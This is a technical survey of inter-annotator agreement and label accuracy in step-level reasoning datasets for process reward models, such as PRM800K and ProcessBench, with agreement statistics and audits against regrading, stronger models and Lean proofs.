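This kappa is calculated from the published figures; the team did not report it. It depends only slightly on the assumption of equal rejection rates. If one labeller had rejected all 13 and the other only one, kappa would be 0.13. The small number of rejections affects it more. If the labellers had both rejected three of the 13, kappa would be about 0.35.

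The same calculation for five of the ten systems gives a wide spread.

| How the system was trained and chose its answer | Either labeller rejected | Both rejected | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers; majority vote | 31.7% | 7.9% | 0.25 |
| Human-written solutions; majority vote | 18.0% | 4.8% | 0.35 |
| Human-written solutions; PRM chose | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.11 |
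| Reinforcement learning with an ORM; ORM chose | 8.4% | 2.6% | 0.44 |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with an ORM; ORM chose | 6.8% | 0.0% | −0.04 |

The last system produced the paper's headline result, a reasoning error rate of 3.4%. That figure is the midpoint between 6.8%, the share of solutions that at least one labeller rejected, and zero, the share that both rejected. The system's reasoning may be almost perfect, or it may contain subtle errors that each labeller caught only some of the time.

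Large differences between systems are still clear despite this uncertainty. Even if every rejection of the last system's solutions was right, its error rate would be 6.8%, below the 7.9% of the first system's solutions that both labellers rejected. But four of the ten systems had average error rates between 3.4% and 3.8%, which are too close to rank using these labels. The researchers warn that the error rates contain considerable noise.

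Across all ten systems, the estimated raw agreement averages 89% and the estimated kappa averages 0.24, compared with the published 87% and 0.34. The published figures may cover a somewhat different set of labels, so the estimates for individual systems are approximate.

### PRM800K: a test against researchers' labels

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues compared labellers' judgments with the researchers' rather than with each other's. Before the main phase, each labeller judged 30 solutions in which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. Labellers who matched the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue.

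The team then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling. They removed people whose work had become too poor and wrote material to teach the rest about common mistakes.

The 75% threshold is a minimum for admission, so we can't tell from it how well the admitted labellers did. The test is also imprecise because it has only 30 questions. Someone who would match the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has a 28% chance of passing, and someone who would match them 80% of the time has a 24% chance of failing.

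The threshold doesn't measure agreement between labellers either. Researchers could mark several steps in a solution as reasonable to reject, so two labellers could choose different steps and both pass. The test also concerned incorrect steps, so it did little to prevent disagreements over whether a step was positive or neutral.

The paper's appendices on data collection and labelling instructions contain no kappa, alpha or rate of agreement between labellers. Other researchers could estimate agreement from the test labels, which OpenAI released with a code for each labeller. However, their results would apply only to solutions that researchers had picked for testing, which may have clearer errors than the average solution in the dataset.

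Lightman and colleagues also left some labels out of training. The full release has about 1.09 million step labels on 102,000 solutions, over a third more of each than the training set. The extra labels are the test labels and those from solutions that labellers could not finish, some of which were probably the hardest to judge.

### ProcessBench: three matching labels

Zheng and colleagues asked three experts to find the first error in each solution. If the three disagreed, a fourth person labelled the solution, and then a fifth if necessary, until three had given the same answer. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, even though all the labellers had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam.

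For the solutions that remained, the researchers reported how often the first three labellers were unanimous.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These rates can look misleadingly low next to agreement rates for two people, because all three labellers have to agree. If three labellers each independently chose the right step 80% of the time, all three would choose it only 51% of the time. Labellers can also agree more easily on a correct solution, since "no error" is a single label while an error could be at any of several steps.

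Agreement fell steadily as the problems got harder. Among solutions with an error, the share that needed a fifth labeller rose from 12.1% for GSM8K to 26.6% for Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the task is inherently difficult. Unclear rules about gaps in the argument could also lower agreement on harder problems, because their solutions tend to have more gaps.

The table excludes the solutions that caused the most disagreement, which were those that failed to get three matching labels. Across the four sources, the first three labellers were unanimous on about 66% of the solutions the team kept. They can't have been unanimous on any of the excluded solutions, so if those made up 30% of the total, they were unanimous on only about 46% of all solutions.

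Any two of the first three experts gave the same answer for between 50% and 64% of all solutions, and for 72% to 77% of the solutions the team kept. These figures are calculated from the same published rates, and they are ranges because three people can disagree in different ways.

Three labellers can agree and still be wrong. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems, the labellers found no error in a solution whose final answer didn't match the answer key. The team discarded these solutions as well.

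### Hard2Verify and MR-Ben: review without an agreement rate

The solutions in Hard2Verify took much longer to label, at 90 minutes on average and up to four hours. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, of whom 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator labelled each solution, which then went through three rounds of review. The annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

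Pandit and colleagues report an average review time of 63 minutes per solution. At 90 minutes of labelling and 63 minutes of review each, 200 solutions would take 510 hours, which is close to the project's stated total of over 500 hours. The 63 minutes therefore probably cover all three reviews of a solution, or about 21 minutes per review.

In their account of the annotation process, the researchers don't say how often reviewers changed a label. That rate would be hard to interpret anyway if the reviewers could see the earlier labels. A reviewer who spends 21 minutes on a proof that took someone else 90 minutes may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen independently.

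Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two annotators separately label each solution in *MR-Ben*, a benchmark of about 6,000 solutions in several subjects, 918 of them in mathematics. If the two annotators disagreed about whether a solution was correct or where the first error was, a quality controller decided. Other annotators then checked that the labels for different solutions to the same problem were consistent, and senior reviewers examined a random 10% of the problems. The paper does not report how often the first two annotators agreed, although the procedure must have produced that information.

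### Near-perfect agreement on simple arithmetic

Labellers can agree almost perfectly when the task is simple. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had at least three people look for the first mistake in each of 300 solutions to multi-step arithmetic problems. The annotators worked from written guidelines and had no special expertise. Alpha was 0.984, and it ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 on three other tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically.

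The team chose tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous. The arithmetic solutions were also short, averaging about five steps, and 85% of them had wrong answers, so the prevalence effect did little to lower alpha. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well people would agree on olympiad proofs, or on solutions that reach the right answer through doubtful reasoning.

In the arithmetic data, 255 of the 300 solutions had wrong final answers, but most labellers marked a mistake in only 238. At least 17 solutions therefore have a wrong answer and no mistake in the majority label. Tyen and colleagues checked answers by exact match, so some right answers may have been rejected for their formatting. Otherwise, most of the people who labelled those solutions must have missed the same errors, in a dataset where labellers agreed almost perfectly.

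### How quality control raises reported agreement

Removing labellers for low agreement raises the reported agreement rate even if all of them are equally good. Suppose that each labeller agrees with the others 80% of the time in the long run, shares 20 solutions with them, and is removed if their agreement on those solutions is below 75%. About a fifth of the labellers would be removed by chance alone. Agreement among the rest, measured on the same solutions, would be about 83%.

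Uesato and colleagues measured their 92% on the same solutions they had used to decide which labellers to remove, and they acknowledge this bias. They expect the effect to be small because most of their labellers were either clearly good or clearly bad. That seems reasonable, and their inspection of the disputed cases also suggests that the four labellers they removed really were worse.

But the 92% describes only the labellers who stayed. If the team had paired people at random, about 38% of the pairs would have included one of the four who were removed, and those pairs agreed less than 75% of the time. Agreement before the removals was therefore probably 86% or lower. A project that uses similar labellers without such a check should expect agreement of 86% or lower.

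Combining several people's labels also gives a higher reliability figure than one person's labels would. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade and a reliability of 0.802 for a panel's average grade. The higher figure is the right one for a project that trains on panel averages, but it would overstate the reliability of the labels for a PRM that learns from one person's label for each step.

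Discarding disputed solutions has a different drawback, because it changes which solutions are in the dataset. That can be sensible for a benchmark, since a model shouldn't lose marks over a step on which experts disagree. But PRMs in use also have to score disputed steps, and ProcessBench doesn't measure how well they handle the kinds of solutions that Zheng and colleagues left out.

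## Agreement on reasoning outside mathematics, and attempts to raise it

Researchers have also measured how often people agree on step-by-step reasoning in everyday instructions, question answering, science, logic and programming, and have mostly found moderate agreement. Several teams tried to raise it by rewriting the instructions, asking a simpler question, having labellers explain their answers or setting difficult cases aside. It is often unclear whether these changes made the labellers better judges.

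The studies used quite different tasks. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, asked whether model-written instructions for everyday tasks, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker, would fail. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, used multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents, such as which of two films has the older director. For the REVEAL dataset, presented in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), annotators judged whether evidence supported factual steps and whether inferences were logical. Annotators for *LSR-Ben* looked for the first wrong step in solutions to science and logic problems. He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, had annotators look for eleven kinds of wasteful or confused behaviour in the logs of AI coding agents.

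| Study | What labellers judged | Labellers per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Whether a procedure has a critical failure | 3 | alpha 0.593 |
| Chang and colleagues | Where the first critical failure is | 3 | alpha 0.307 |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether a step is sound | 2 | 95.1%, alpha 0.726 |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether a response has any unsound step | 2 | 89.9%, alpha 0.735 |
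| *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* | Whether evidence supports a factual step | 5 | alpha 0.49 |
| *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* | Whether a logical step is correct | 5 | alpha 0.46 |
| *LSR-Ben* | Where the first wrong step is | 3 | 72% to 92% unanimous, depending on the subject |
| He and colleagues | Whether a run contains a given defect | 2 | 83%, kappa 0.65 |

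The labelled units range from a single step to an agent's entire run, so comparing these figures doesn't show which studies had more careful labellers.

### Finding a failure and locating it

Chang and colleagues define a critical failure as an omission, unnecessary action, contradiction or vague instruction serious enough to stop someone reaching the goal. Three people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific each listed every critical failure they found in 200 procedures. They agreed moderately well on whether a procedure had a critical failure, but much less on where the first one was, with alpha falling by almost half.

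Some of that drop probably comes from failures that don't belong to any one step. In one example, someone selling a share in a jointly owned flat has to notify the other owners and then wait 30 days in case they want to buy it. In the model's procedure, the seller sends the notice in step 2, a notary prepares the sale agreement in step 3 and the transfer is completed in step 4, with no wait. One labeller could reasonably mark step 3 and another step 4, though both have noticed the same omission. In the nut recipe, the model leaves out cooking times and doesn't say when the lid should be on, and a labeller could mark those omissions at any of several steps.

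In other cases, labellers may have found different failures. Counting neighbouring steps as a match, as Yeadon and colleagues did for physics solutions, would help distinguish these two explanations.

### How small disagreements about steps add up

Chu and colleagues' annotators judged each step before they saw the model's final answer, so the answer couldn't influence them. Two of the six annotators labelled each response, and they agreed on whether a step was sound for 95.1% of 12,101 steps. When one rejected a step, the other also rejected it about 75% of the time.

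Even a low rate of disagreement about steps can affect many responses. If two labellers disagree about a share *d* of steps, independently from one step to the next, the chance that they disagree somewhere in a response of *n* steps is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

The responses averaged about 4.7 such steps, so a disagreement rate of 4.9% should affect about 21% of responses if disagreements fall at random. Chu and colleagues report disputes over soundness in 595 of 2,598 responses, or 22.9%. The published rates imply about 595 disputed steps in total, so nearly every affected response had just one. If the disputes had clustered in a few confusing responses, they would have affected a smaller share.

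At the same rate, two labellers would disagree on at least one step in half of all solutions with 13.7 steps, the average length in *LSR-Ben*, and in 78% of solutions with 30 steps. A PRM can reject a whole solution because of one low-scoring step, so a high agreement rate per step overstates how consistent its training data are.

Both annotators found something unsound in about 530 of the responses that Chu and colleagues collected, but they disagreed about another step in more than 60% of these.

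The rules for judging steps may have caused some of these disputes. The main definition allows an inference to rest on any preceding step, but the list of failure codes requires those steps to be sound. Suppose a model gives a director the wrong birth year and then correctly concludes from that year that he is the older of the two. The conclusion is sound under the main definition but unsound under the failure code. Two careful annotators could therefore agree about the birth year but disagree about the conclusion. Chu and colleagues don't report how many disputes were of this kind.

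Disagreements accumulate in the other datasets too. In REVEAL, 18% of answers had at least one step for which no three annotators chose the same label. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators agreed on 83% of judgements about individual defects, but each run required eleven such judgements. If their disagreements were independent, two annotators would agree on all eleven for only about 12% of runs.

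### What makes a defect easy to agree on

Agreement in He and colleagues varied widely by type of defect. These are the two highest and two lowest kappas, before any adjudication:

| Defect | What the annotator looks for | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate step | The agent repeats nearly the same action when nothing has changed | 89% | 0.77 |
| Long chain | The run is much longer than it should be | 88% | 0.75 |
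| Wrapper workflow | A layer of the workflow only passes work along | 76% | 0.52 |
| Weak tool | A suitable tool exists but the model struggles to find or use it | 74% | 0.47 |

He et al. attribute the spread in agreement across defect types to how locally visible each defect is. An annotator can see a repeated action in the log but has to infer whether a workflow layer is useful. The prevalence effect doesn't explain the spread, because the published figures imply chance agreement of about 50% for every type.

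"Locally" doesn't quite fit the second row, since a long chain is a property of the whole run. The two easier defects may be alike in that the main evidence for them is in the log, whereas judging a weak tool means imagining what the agent would have done with a better one. Labeling the easier two is not purely mechanical, however. For example, rerunning a test after editing the code is not a duplicate step, so annotators have to decide whether the repetition had a purpose.

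The *LSR-Ben* figures for each subject only partly fit this idea. All three annotators agreed on 87% of the accepted physics solutions and 76% of the accepted biology solutions, and the share of errors involving incorrect outside knowledge was more than twice as large in biology. However, agreement was lowest, at 72%, on a mixed set of logic problems, which had the shortest solutions and few knowledge errors. The subject figures average about 81%, but the paper reports 76.4% for the whole benchmark.

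People may also differ in what they expect reasoning to look like. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged whether steps were helpful, mathematically accurate, consistent with earlier steps and correct overall. Agreement varied greatly, which the paper tentatively attributes to differences in their own reasoning styles.

### Rewriting the instructions

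In Chang and colleagues' first pilots, alpha was only 0.273. Some annotators treated any difference from the reference procedure as critical, while others missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. The first mistake suggests that the rules were unclear or that some annotators were too strict, and the second suggests a lack of care or skill.

The team rewrote the training materials and added examples of critical and harmless differences. It then gave candidates a short test and kept the three who showed the best understanding. With these changes, alpha reached 0.593. The new examples probably helped people apply the rule, but choosing the best candidates could have raised agreement even if the instructions had stayed the same.

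The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the main text doesn't specify whether 0.273 measures agreement that a failure occurred or agreement on where it occurred. If it measures agreement on where, the comparable final figure is 0.307, a gain of only 0.034.

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) also revised their instructions after several pilots. Three experts judged whether a model's whole response to a question about an image was correct, including any reasoning it showed. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75%. The question was yes-or-no, so average agreement between two experts rose from 74% to 83%.

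The main change was to tell the experts to look for major errors and omissions. In the pilots, some had objected to points they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The new instructions meant they could ignore such points, which was a sensible way to make the question easier. Asking about omissions also gave the experts a reason to reject a solution with a logical gap, even if every line was true.

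Unanimity can also rise because people accept more responses. Three people who each accepted 90% of responses at random would be unanimous 73% of the time. These experts accepted fewer, at least on knowledge and mathematics questions, where they found flawed reasoning in about 40% of the responses with correct answers. If they rejected 40% of all responses both before and after the revision, alpha would have risen from about 0.46 to 0.65.

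Yasunaga and colleagues don't say whether the two unanimity rates come from the same responses, so easier material could account for some of the improvement. The new rules' instruction to ignore minor errors also wouldn't suit projects like Hard2Verify, where annotators had to document them.

### Asking a coarser question

Chang and colleagues' final alpha rose from 0.307 to 0.593 when they ignored where the first failure was and counted only whether there was one. Both figures come from the same people labelling the same procedures, and the rise was due to an easier question rather than better judgement.

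That was a reasonable choice because they wanted a reward for complete procedures. Training with an automatic judge of critical failures raised three models' scores on their benchmark by more than ten points each. But a single verdict on a procedure is closer to the label used to train an ORM, and the lower agreement figure is the relevant one for training a PRM on the location of failures.

Coarser labels don't always produce much more agreement. When Chu and colleagues combined each annotator's step labels into a verdict on the whole response, alpha barely changed, from 0.726 to 0.735, and raw agreement fell from 95.1% to 89.9%. Their annotators had already given each step a yes-or-no label. Combining these labels removed disputes within responses that both annotators rejected, but it also let one disputed step change the verdict on an otherwise sound response.

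Another way to simplify the task is to give annotators fewer labels to choose from. REVEAL has a "partially attributable" label for factual steps that the evidence supports only in part. Chu and colleagues had no such label and counted an entire step as unsound if it contained one unsupported claim. This may be one reason their alpha was higher than REVEAL's 0.49, but the two projects also used different questions, annotators and rules.

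A label that merges several kinds of error can hide disagreement about what went wrong. Chu and colleagues asked annotators to choose a reason for each step they rejected, such as an unsupported fact or an invalid inference. When two annotators rejected the same step, they gave the same main reason only 82% of the time.

### Written reasons, discussion and adjudication

Asking labellers to explain their decisions may make them more careful, and it gives reviewers their reasoning to examine. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three computer-science graduate students judge each of 1,128 runs by AI agents that operate computers. The students watched the entire run, decided whether the agent had completed its task and wrote down the reasons for their decision.

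The annotators were unanimous on 75% of the runs, and pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time on average. Two senior reviewers then discussed each of the 282 disputed runs until they reached a decision. During this process, the team discarded 109 runs because of remaining quality problems.

The 75% covers only the first round of labels, so it doesn't measure the effect of the senior review. It doesn't measure the effect of written reasons either, because the team had no comparison group that worked without them. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797. Ordinary alpha can't exceed about 0.67 with two possible labels and 83.3% agreement, so the 0.797 must include some adjustment and isn't comparable with the other alphas here.

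Senior review also misses some mistakes. When the team re-examined 373 candidates for a set of especially difficult runs, it found 18 that were mislabeled. Measuring the reliability of the final labels would require a different group of annotators and reviewers to repeat the process on the same runs.

For *LSR-Ben*, the original annotators settled disputes themselves. If a solution's three annotators disagreed about its first wrong step, each read the others' labels and reasons, then either changed their own label or explained why the others were wrong. Those who still disagreed read these explanations and could change their labels. The team discarded the solution if all three labels still differed after this second round.

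The LSR-Ben team discarded about 15% of solutions, including some that labellers accepted despite a wrong final answer. The ProcessBench team discarded about 30%, but its labellers had no such discussion, so LSR-Ben's lower rate is not evidence that science and logic are easier to label than mathematics. The *LSR-Ben* paper presents its unanimity rates as evidence that the discussion worked, which suggests that the rates include labels people changed after seeing their colleagues' answers.

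Discussion can improve labels when someone points out an overlooked mistake, but it can also lead a labeller who was right to give in to two confident colleagues. Both outcomes raise agreement, and counting how many people switched would not distinguish them without an independent check of who was right.

### Experts and crowd workers

Several teams paid experts to do the labelling. Yasunaga and colleagues offered 250 US dollars an hour to specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects, and the science labellers for *LSR-Ben* had degrees in the relevant subjects. Experts can catch mistakes that others would miss, but none of these teams measured the benefit by having crowd workers label the same material.

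Comparisons between projects reveal little about whether expertise improves agreement, because the tasks were so different. Tyen and colleagues' labellers had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly on short arithmetic solutions, while the doctoral-level labellers for ProcessBench often disagreed about olympiad problems. Chang and colleagues excluded procedures that required specialist knowledge, but their Prolific workers still struggled in the pilots, mainly with deciding what counted as critical, a question that a degree wouldn't have settled.

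### Removing difficult cases

Researchers can also raise measured agreement by removing difficult material before or after people label it. Chu and colleagues had two screeners check 1,300 questions before the main labelling. They kept a question only if it was clear and the documents supported a single answer that matched the answer key. This removed 434 questions, 155 of them because they were ambiguous or badly posed.

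Without this screening, annotators could have blamed a model for failing to answer an impossible question. But the 95.1% agreement therefore applies only to responses to well-posed questions. The screening removed 345 of the 600 questions from MuSiQue, one of the three source datasets.

After labelling, the REVEAL team separated out the answers that contained a low-agreement step. It tested models only on the remaining 82% and released the others as examples of difficult or borderline cases. The dataset's published alphas are low partly because the team measured agreement before making this split. The same labels would show higher agreement on the 82% alone.

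For *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had two AI models separately label every step of written reasoning about audio recordings. Two people then reviewed 200 solutions on which the models had agreed completely. The reviewers agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions and more than 85% of error types.

These are high figures for a difficult task, but they cover only solutions on which two models' labels readily agreed. For the others, Zhao and colleagues used two human annotators, with a third to settle disputes, and discarded any solution on which all three differed. They also removed some of the most disputed solutions before anyone labelled them, because the reasoning was poor, the text had not divided properly into steps, or the models' labels seemed unreliable. Their account of the review gives no agreement rate for the disputed solutions that people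 labelled.

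## Checks of accepted labels against regrading, stronger models and formal proof

A label can pass all of a project's quality checks and still be wrong. The direct way to measure how often this happens is to have someone regrade the steps in a random sample of accepted labels without seeing the first verdict. The results should separate wrong steps that the labeller passed (false acceptance) from sound steps that the labeller rejected (false rejection).

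Nobody seems to have published such a regrading of PRM800K or ProcessBench. For human labels, there is one second-hand estimate and a few mistakes that the labelling teams noticed themselves. Researchers have audited machine-made labels more often, though usually on small samples.

### The 80% figure for PRM800K

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label about 84,000 solutions to questions in law, biology, mathematics and other subjects. They estimate that about 75% of the solutions are labeled correctly and call this comparable to PRM800K, whose accuracy they put at around 80%.

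Their only support for the 80% is a footnote citing a GitHub discussion. The footnote gives no sample size, grader or error rates by direction. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, an index of discussions about the dataset, lists two threads that could be that discussion, judging by their titles. One asks about the correctness of the step ratings and the other about incorrect training data. Each has three comments, which would be weak evidence for a claim about 800,000 labels.

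A developer also needs to know whether the 80% refers to solutions or to steps before using it as an error rate. PRM800K has about 11 labelled steps per solution. Assuming mistakes fall at random, about 98% of individual labels are right if 80% of solutions have no wrong label. If the 80% refers to individual labels instead, only about 9% of solutions have no wrong label.

### Mistakes that labelling teams found in their own data

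Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that labellers had rejected even though the answer was right. The researchers would have accepted one, the fish problem with the blank step. They did not dispute the other four rejections, including that of the cookie solution, whose only visible flaw is a calculator's rounding error.

Five rejections are too few to estimate how often the researchers would overturn one. They overturned one of the five, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 72%. All five solutions came from the same system, and labellers had rejected all of them, so they can't be used to measure false acceptance.

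For the team's validation data, two people labelled 162 solutions (913 steps), and the researchers settled the disagreements. A count of how often the researchers overruled each labeller, and in which direction, would be more informative than the five examples.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that labellers had passed despite a wrong final answer, which were fewer than 1% of cases. This rate of false acceptance is low, but the check can only detect false acceptance when the final answer is wrong. The team had chosen equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so if the 1% refers to all solutions, the rate among those with wrong answers could be up to about 2%.

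The labellers also had the reference answers, so they knew that any solution with a wrong final answer contained an error. They had no such clue for the 1,700 solutions with right answers, of which they rejected 521 and passed 1,179. The procedure does not recheck those 1,179 verdicts or test whether labellers who noticed an error marked it at the right step.

Some of the discarded solutions may have been sound, because either the answer key or the language model that compared the final answers with it could have been wrong.

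### Human audits of machine-made labels

To check their labelling model, Zeng and colleagues drew 30 questions at random. For each, they reviewed one solution that the model had passed and two in which it had flagged an error. They agreed with 83% of the passes and 70% of the flags.

These percentages show how often a given verdict is right. They don't directly show how often the model rejects a sound solution, which also depends on how many solutions it passes and flags. Applying the two rates to the whole dataset gives these approximate counts:

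| | Researchers would accept | Researchers would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Model passed the solution | 30,650 | 6,300 |
| Model flagged an error | 14,150 | 33,000 |

On these estimates, the model passed about 16% of faulty solutions (6,300 of 39,300) and flagged about 32% of sound ones (14,150 of 44,800). The 32% is probably too high, because the researchers may also have disagreed with a flag when the solution's error was at a different step. Both rates are uncertain. With only 30 passes in the sample, the 83% could plausibly be as low as 66% or as high as 93%.

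The model's verdicts depended heavily on its instructions. When Zeng and colleagues used a shorter prompt, without the definitions of good and bad steps or the correct final answer, the model's agreement with the researchers on the 30 solutions it had originally passed fell from 83% to 7%. The researchers had accepted about 25 of those solutions, so with the shorter prompt the model must have rejected at least 23 of them. Agreement on the solutions it had originally flagged fell only from 70% to 62%.

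Other papers report similar audits. One is *MPBench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reasoning about text and images. A language model wrote the benchmark's faulty steps.

| Study | Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRO-Step* | The research team | All steps in 50 solution paths | Agreed with 84% of labels |
| *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* | The research team | 450 step labels from 150 examples | Changed 46 labels (10.2%) |
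| *MPBench* | One author and two undergraduates | 300 machine-written faulty steps | Over 95% agreement |

The results aren't comparable, because the checkers did different tasks. The *MPBench* annotators knew which steps were meant to be wrong, and judged whether each was plausible and matched the intended type of error. That is much easier than finding an error in an unmarked solution, and it doesn't test the steps labelled correct.

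In the test-generation study, the team reviewed existing labels and corrected those it disagreed with. Reviewers may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves, so the 10.2% error rate could be an underestimate. Even at that rate, about 28% of three-step examples would contain at least one wrong label if the errors fell at random. The corrections also affected the evaluation of the team's PRM, which scored 77.1% on the corrected labels but could have scored anywhere from 67% to 87% on the original ones.

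Before training that PRM, the team filtered its data by comparing Monte Carlo labels with a language model's judgements. It kept a solution path only if the two agreed on every step, which left 23,100 of 55,200 paths. With three steps per path, agreement on roughly 75% of steps would leave about that many. In describing the human check, the team didn't specify whether the 450 labels had passed this filter. If they had, about one label in ten was wrong even where two quite different methods agreed.

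### When the regrader is wrong

A regrader's verdict isn't the truth either. Suppose that a label is wrong with probability *e*, that a regrader is wrong with probability *r*, and that their mistakes are independent. If there are only two labels to choose from, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d = e(1-r) + r(1-e)$$

In *PRO-Step*, researchers disagreed with 16% of the machine's labels. If the researchers made no mistakes, 16% of the labels were wrong. If the researchers and the machine made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each was wrong on about 9% of steps. If the researchers' only mistakes were ones they shared with the machine, on another 10% of steps, the machine's error rate would be 26%, with agreement still at 84%.

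People who check a machine's labels are likely to share its mistakes when both follow the same rules. In *PRO-Step*, a step was bad by default and good only if it made a verifiable contribution to the answer, so a true sentence that repeated earlier reasoning counted as bad. The researchers audited the machine's labels using the same criteria, so they could catch labels that misapplied the rule, but not poor labels that the rule itself produced.

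### Stronger models as regraders

The *PRO-Step* team also had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps that a smaller model, QwQ-32B, had already labelled. Both models used the same criteria. They agreed on 402 of the 499 steps with usable labels, for a kappa of 0.61, but agreement varied greatly with the type of step:

| Type of step | Steps compared | Agreement | Kappa | Share of the PRM's training steps |
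|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the final answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 | 28.3% |
| Searching for documents | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 71.2% |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 | 0.5% |

The kappa of 0.12 measures agreement between two models, so it isn't evidence of how well people agree on reasoning steps, and it doesn't show which model was wrong. The team attributes the low agreement to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds useful information. Reasoning-only steps were too rare to affect this PRM much, but they are the most like the steps in a mathematical solution.

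Stronger models have found real faults in material that people had accepted. OpenAI used a pipeline of AI agents to look for broken tasks in a coding benchmark, then had people review tasks it had flagged. None of the reviewed tasks had "not broken" as its most common human verdict. The people and the agents agreed less on what was wrong, with overlapping reasons in 74% of cases. Inadequate tests were the most common human verdict for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

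That result supports using models to find suspicious items for people to examine. However, it concerns faulty tasks rather than wrong step labels, and the upheld objections don't show how many faults the agents missed.

In the closest case for step labels, four commercial models all disputed Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' labels on 26 of 200 proofs. Those labels came from Lean and a reviewing model, not from people, and the disagreement is still unresolved. If the labels on all 26 proofs are wrong, each model's score in that comparison could be up to 13 points too low.

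A model that has learned from human labels is a particularly poor check on them. If PRM800K's labellers tended to reject true steps that took too long to verify, a PRM trained on their labels would probably learn to do the same and confirm the rejections. General-purpose models depend less on one set of labels, but PRM800K has been public since 2023 and may be in their training data.

Yeadon and colleagues combined two sets of labels for 237 physics solutions, and their lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which set each proposed label came from. This prevented bias towards either set, but the final labels still reflect one person's standards. Those standards matter most for the 154 solutions with right answers, of which 24 were judged to contain an error. If another adjudicator had reversed five of those 24 verdicts, the error rate would have dropped from 16% to 12%.

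### Formal proof as a reference standard

The proof checker Lean can settle some disputes that people and language models can't. If Lean accepts a formal version of a step, the formal claim follows from what came before. Someone still has to check that the formal claim matches the written sentence, but that is usually easier than checking the mathematics.

In the pen problem, for example, Lean could prove that 13 × 13 is not 159 and that a square has the largest area for a given perimeter. It couldn't determine whether the solver should have proved the claim about squares, because that depends on the labelling rules. It would also help little with a phrase like "2 days in a day", which has no sensible formal version.

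A failed step is much weaker evidence, because Lean rejects a step if the commands supplied with it don't complete the proof, even if the claim is true. The person or model translating the step may have applied an equation in the wrong direction, or relied on an automatic proof search that wasn't powerful enough. To show that a claim is false, someone has to prove its negation, as with 13 × 13.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues saw this difference when they audited their data before filtering it. They gave Claude Opus 5 100 sampled proofs without the Lean-based labels and asked it to find the first error, if any, in each. It returned 99 usable answers.

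| Lean-based label | Proofs | Claude found an error | Claude found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 1 | 51 |
| Incorrect | 47 | 27 | 20 |

The model's judgments conflicted with 2% of the labels marking a proof as correct and 43% of those marking one as incorrect. The team then dropped coding-related categories that made up over a third of the incorrect proofs.

Some false rejections probably remain, because Claude had also judged 26 of 60 rejected steps sound in the two largest categories that the team kept. The researchers think most of these were correct steps that failed for formal reasons and were put in the wrong category. The two categories account for about half of the incorrect proofs that survived this filter. If Claude was right, the first step marked wrong is sound in roughly a fifth of all the surviving incorrect proofs, not counting mistakes in the other categories.

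But Claude may have been too lenient. A judge that tends to accept plausible arguments would dispute very few correct proofs and miss many errors in incorrect ones, which is the pattern in the table. The judge also came from the same family as the Claude models that wrote the proofs, so it may be especially likely to accept their mistakes. Testing it on proofs with known errors would show how often it misses them.

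Lean can also accept a step whose written argument is inadequate. Some of its commands search for a proof automatically, so a sentence such as "this clearly holds" can pass because Lean found the reason that the solver left out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a second model check that the prose and the formal proof stated the same mathematics. Even when they do, the prose may not adequately justify the claim, and a labeller following the Hard2Verify rules could be right to reject a step that Lean had proved.

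## Statistical models of graded labels and of the people who give them

An agreement figure doesn't show whether labellers differed because one was strict, because one was careless or because the step was borderline. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* similarly notes that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in exam marking.

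Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, developed statistical models for exams and questionnaires. These models estimate the quality of a piece of work and the habits of its markers at the same time. Researchers now also fit them to ratings of AI output, but nobody seems to have published a fit to PRM800K or any other large set of human step labels.

### Placing a step on a scale of quality

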